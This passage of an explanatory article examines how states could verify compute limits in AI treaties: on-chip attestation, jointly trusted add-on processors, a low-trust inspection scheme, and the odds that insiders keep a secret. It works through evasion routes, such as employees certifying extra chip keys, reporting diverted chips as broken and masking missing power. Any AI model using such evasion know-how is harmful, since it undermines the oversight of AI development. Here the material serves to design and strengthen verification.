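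Recording all the traffic between individual chips would also need the chipmaker's help, because those connections are proprietary and engineers would have to redesign them. Recorders placed between servers don't need that help, but they capture less of the traffic.

The verifier also needs to repeat some of the prover's calculations. If it uses the same model of chip, which would be convenient, both sets of chips could contain the same hidden circuit. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts. The verifier could instead simulate the AI chip, but only for tiny samples, because simulation takes about 10,000 times as much computing.

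None of the technical layers is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation.

### A processor both sides trust, or none

Some researchers want to build a separate processor that both states can trust, and attach it to the AI chips. The processor would check what the AI chips are doing and, in some versions, stop them from breaking the agreed rules. The best-known proposals are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs.

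The add-on moves trust from the chipmaker to whoever designs, makes and inspects it. The states could develop it together, publish the design, watch its production and take random samples apart. It can be much simpler than a GPU, and its designers can put security ahead of speed. But its makers will have to create and protect its keys. That raises all the same questions about key provisioning, though the states could settle them before production starts.

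The AI chip's designer would still matter, since the add-on has to connect to the chip and interpret the data that passes between them. If the chip encrypts that data, the add-on needs the decryption key. An add-on that can stop chips also gives great power to whoever controls it, so Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The field is still small, and FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 160 H100s.

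Cankaya thinks the two states can do without a jointly trusted chip. In this plan, each state relies on simple devices it made itself, while guards and inspectors make sure nobody has rewired or replaced them. The prover keeps its confidential records, and the verifier receives only hashes of them. Later the verifier can pick some records at random and have them checked in a sealed-off facility, where devices from different suppliers repeat the work and compare their answers.

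Cankaya argues that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Nothing in this system would depend on NVIDIA's signature, so the prover would gain very little from extra keys or copies of keys.

Cankaya also wants the plan to work with existing chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each, those limits are $250 million and $25 million. These are goals for a working draft, and Cankaya says the draft's analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped.

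Cankaya's plan also suits some states better than others. The United States and China can make simple chips at home, but a state without a chip factory would have to trust an ally's. And the equipment monitors only the buildings where it is installed, so it can't detect a secret site.

| Plan | Whom the verifier has to trust | Would extra keys or key copies defeat it? | What it still needs from the chipmaker |
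|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip attestation | The chipmaker | Yes | Honest circuits, firmware and reference values, and a count of the chips made |
| All six layers | No single party | They would defeat only the on-chip layer | True performance figures, help with recording traffic between chips, and a count |
| Jointly trusted add-on | Whoever designs, makes and inspects the add-on | Not if they concern the AI chip, but false keys for the add-on could | A connection that works as described, and a count |
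| Cankaya's low-trust system | The verifier's own devices, and the guards | No | A count |

Every plan needs a count of chips, because some might go undeclared. Observers at the factory could provide this count instead of the chipmaker. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from production to destruction.

### Would anybody risk it?

People willing to trust the chipmaker a little can argue that cheating would be too risky for it. This argument is less convincing for some kinds of cheating, such as a small misuse that the chipmaker could explain as innocent.

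Suppose three employees with access to a provisioner key certify 200 extra keys over a year, in a factory that issues a million genuine certificates. The prover reports 200 working chips as broken, moves them to a secret site, and replaces them with cheap computers that hold the extra keys. If anyone asks about the surplus certificates, the employees will say that a test station crashed and requested some certificates twice.

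NVIDIA's point about trust in American technology is a good reason for the company itself not to do this. If exposure would cost it $500 billion in market value, even a 1% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $5 billion, far more than the $5 million the 200 chips are worth. But the three employees wouldn't bear that loss, and a government that ordered the scheme might consider a military advantage worth the damage to its chip industry. The story about the test station would also limit the damage, because customers would forgive a mistake more easily than a deliberate betrayal.

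Micron's experience weakens the argument further. The company lost customers after failing a review, even though there was no public proof that it had planted a backdoor. If a chipmaker expects to lose a country's business on suspicion alone, it has less to gain there by behaving well.

### How many people have to keep quiet

Secrets are harder to keep when many people know them. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because the process involves software-enforced approvals, a paper trail and several sign-offs. That makes a secretly added circuit risky. (It helps less if the designers included the circuit from the start and described it as something else.)

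Signing extra keys needs far fewer people. If each person in a secret has an independent probability q of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

1 − (1 − q)^(nt),

where n is the number of people. With q at 2%, a secret shared by 100 people has an 87% chance of coming out in the first year. For three people the chance is 6% in the first year and 45% over ten years. Three people chosen for their loyalty might have a q of only 0.2%, and then the chance over ten years is 6%.

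Whistleblower programmes are meant to raise q. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create one covering chip smuggling, as NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports. This could work well against smuggling, since warehouse workers and drivers can see the servers, but an extra key would give them nothing to see.

Baker and colleagues propose programmes in which employees can confidentially read some of what their employer has declared and regularly meet the verifier in person, perhaps with rewards for reporting violations. A treaty could include everyone at the chipmaker with signing access in these programmes. This would take few resources if only a few dozen people have that access, but Baker and colleagues concede that a violator could restrict the secret to a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance.

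The people using the hidden chips may be a better source of information. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies named for earlier AI models, and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A forbidden project of that size would be hard to keep secret, even if very few people had signed the keys. But a project using 200 chips doesn't need hundreds of engineers, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people any project needs.

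### When a small misuse stays small

If each of six layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be 1 in 64. This calculation doesn't hold for the scheme with 200 keys, because several layers would miss it for the same reason, its small size. Removing 200 of 100,000 chips lowers power use by about 0.2%, and a 1% measurement error could hide 1,000 missing chips.

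Two hundred chips may not matter much, though. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for months. If the employees certified 200 keys every month, they would reach 1,000 after five months, and the missing power would start to exceed the error. The other layers therefore don't prevent the misuse, but they limit how far it can grow. (The prover could install heaters to use up the missing power, but inspectors might find them, and heaters don't produce any AI traffic.)

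If the factory injected the device keys, one employee could copy all 100,000 in an afternoon. No one else at the chipmaker would have to know, and there would be no surplus certificates to explain. A large workforce or a whistleblower programme would therefore offer little protection. The verifier would have to rely on layers of verification that don't use the keys, which might reveal what the chips were really doing.

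A state that cheats could also offer a plausible excuse. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether cheating or a malfunction caused it. If the verifier treats every error as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, cheating becomes safer. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on an investigation that deepens in steps until it establishes error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

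The verifier can avoid most of this argument over surplus certificates by refusing their keys, because no genuine chip needs them. Refusing a key because somebody may have copied it is much harder to justify, since that also disqualifies a working $25,000 chip whose owner may have done nothing wrong.
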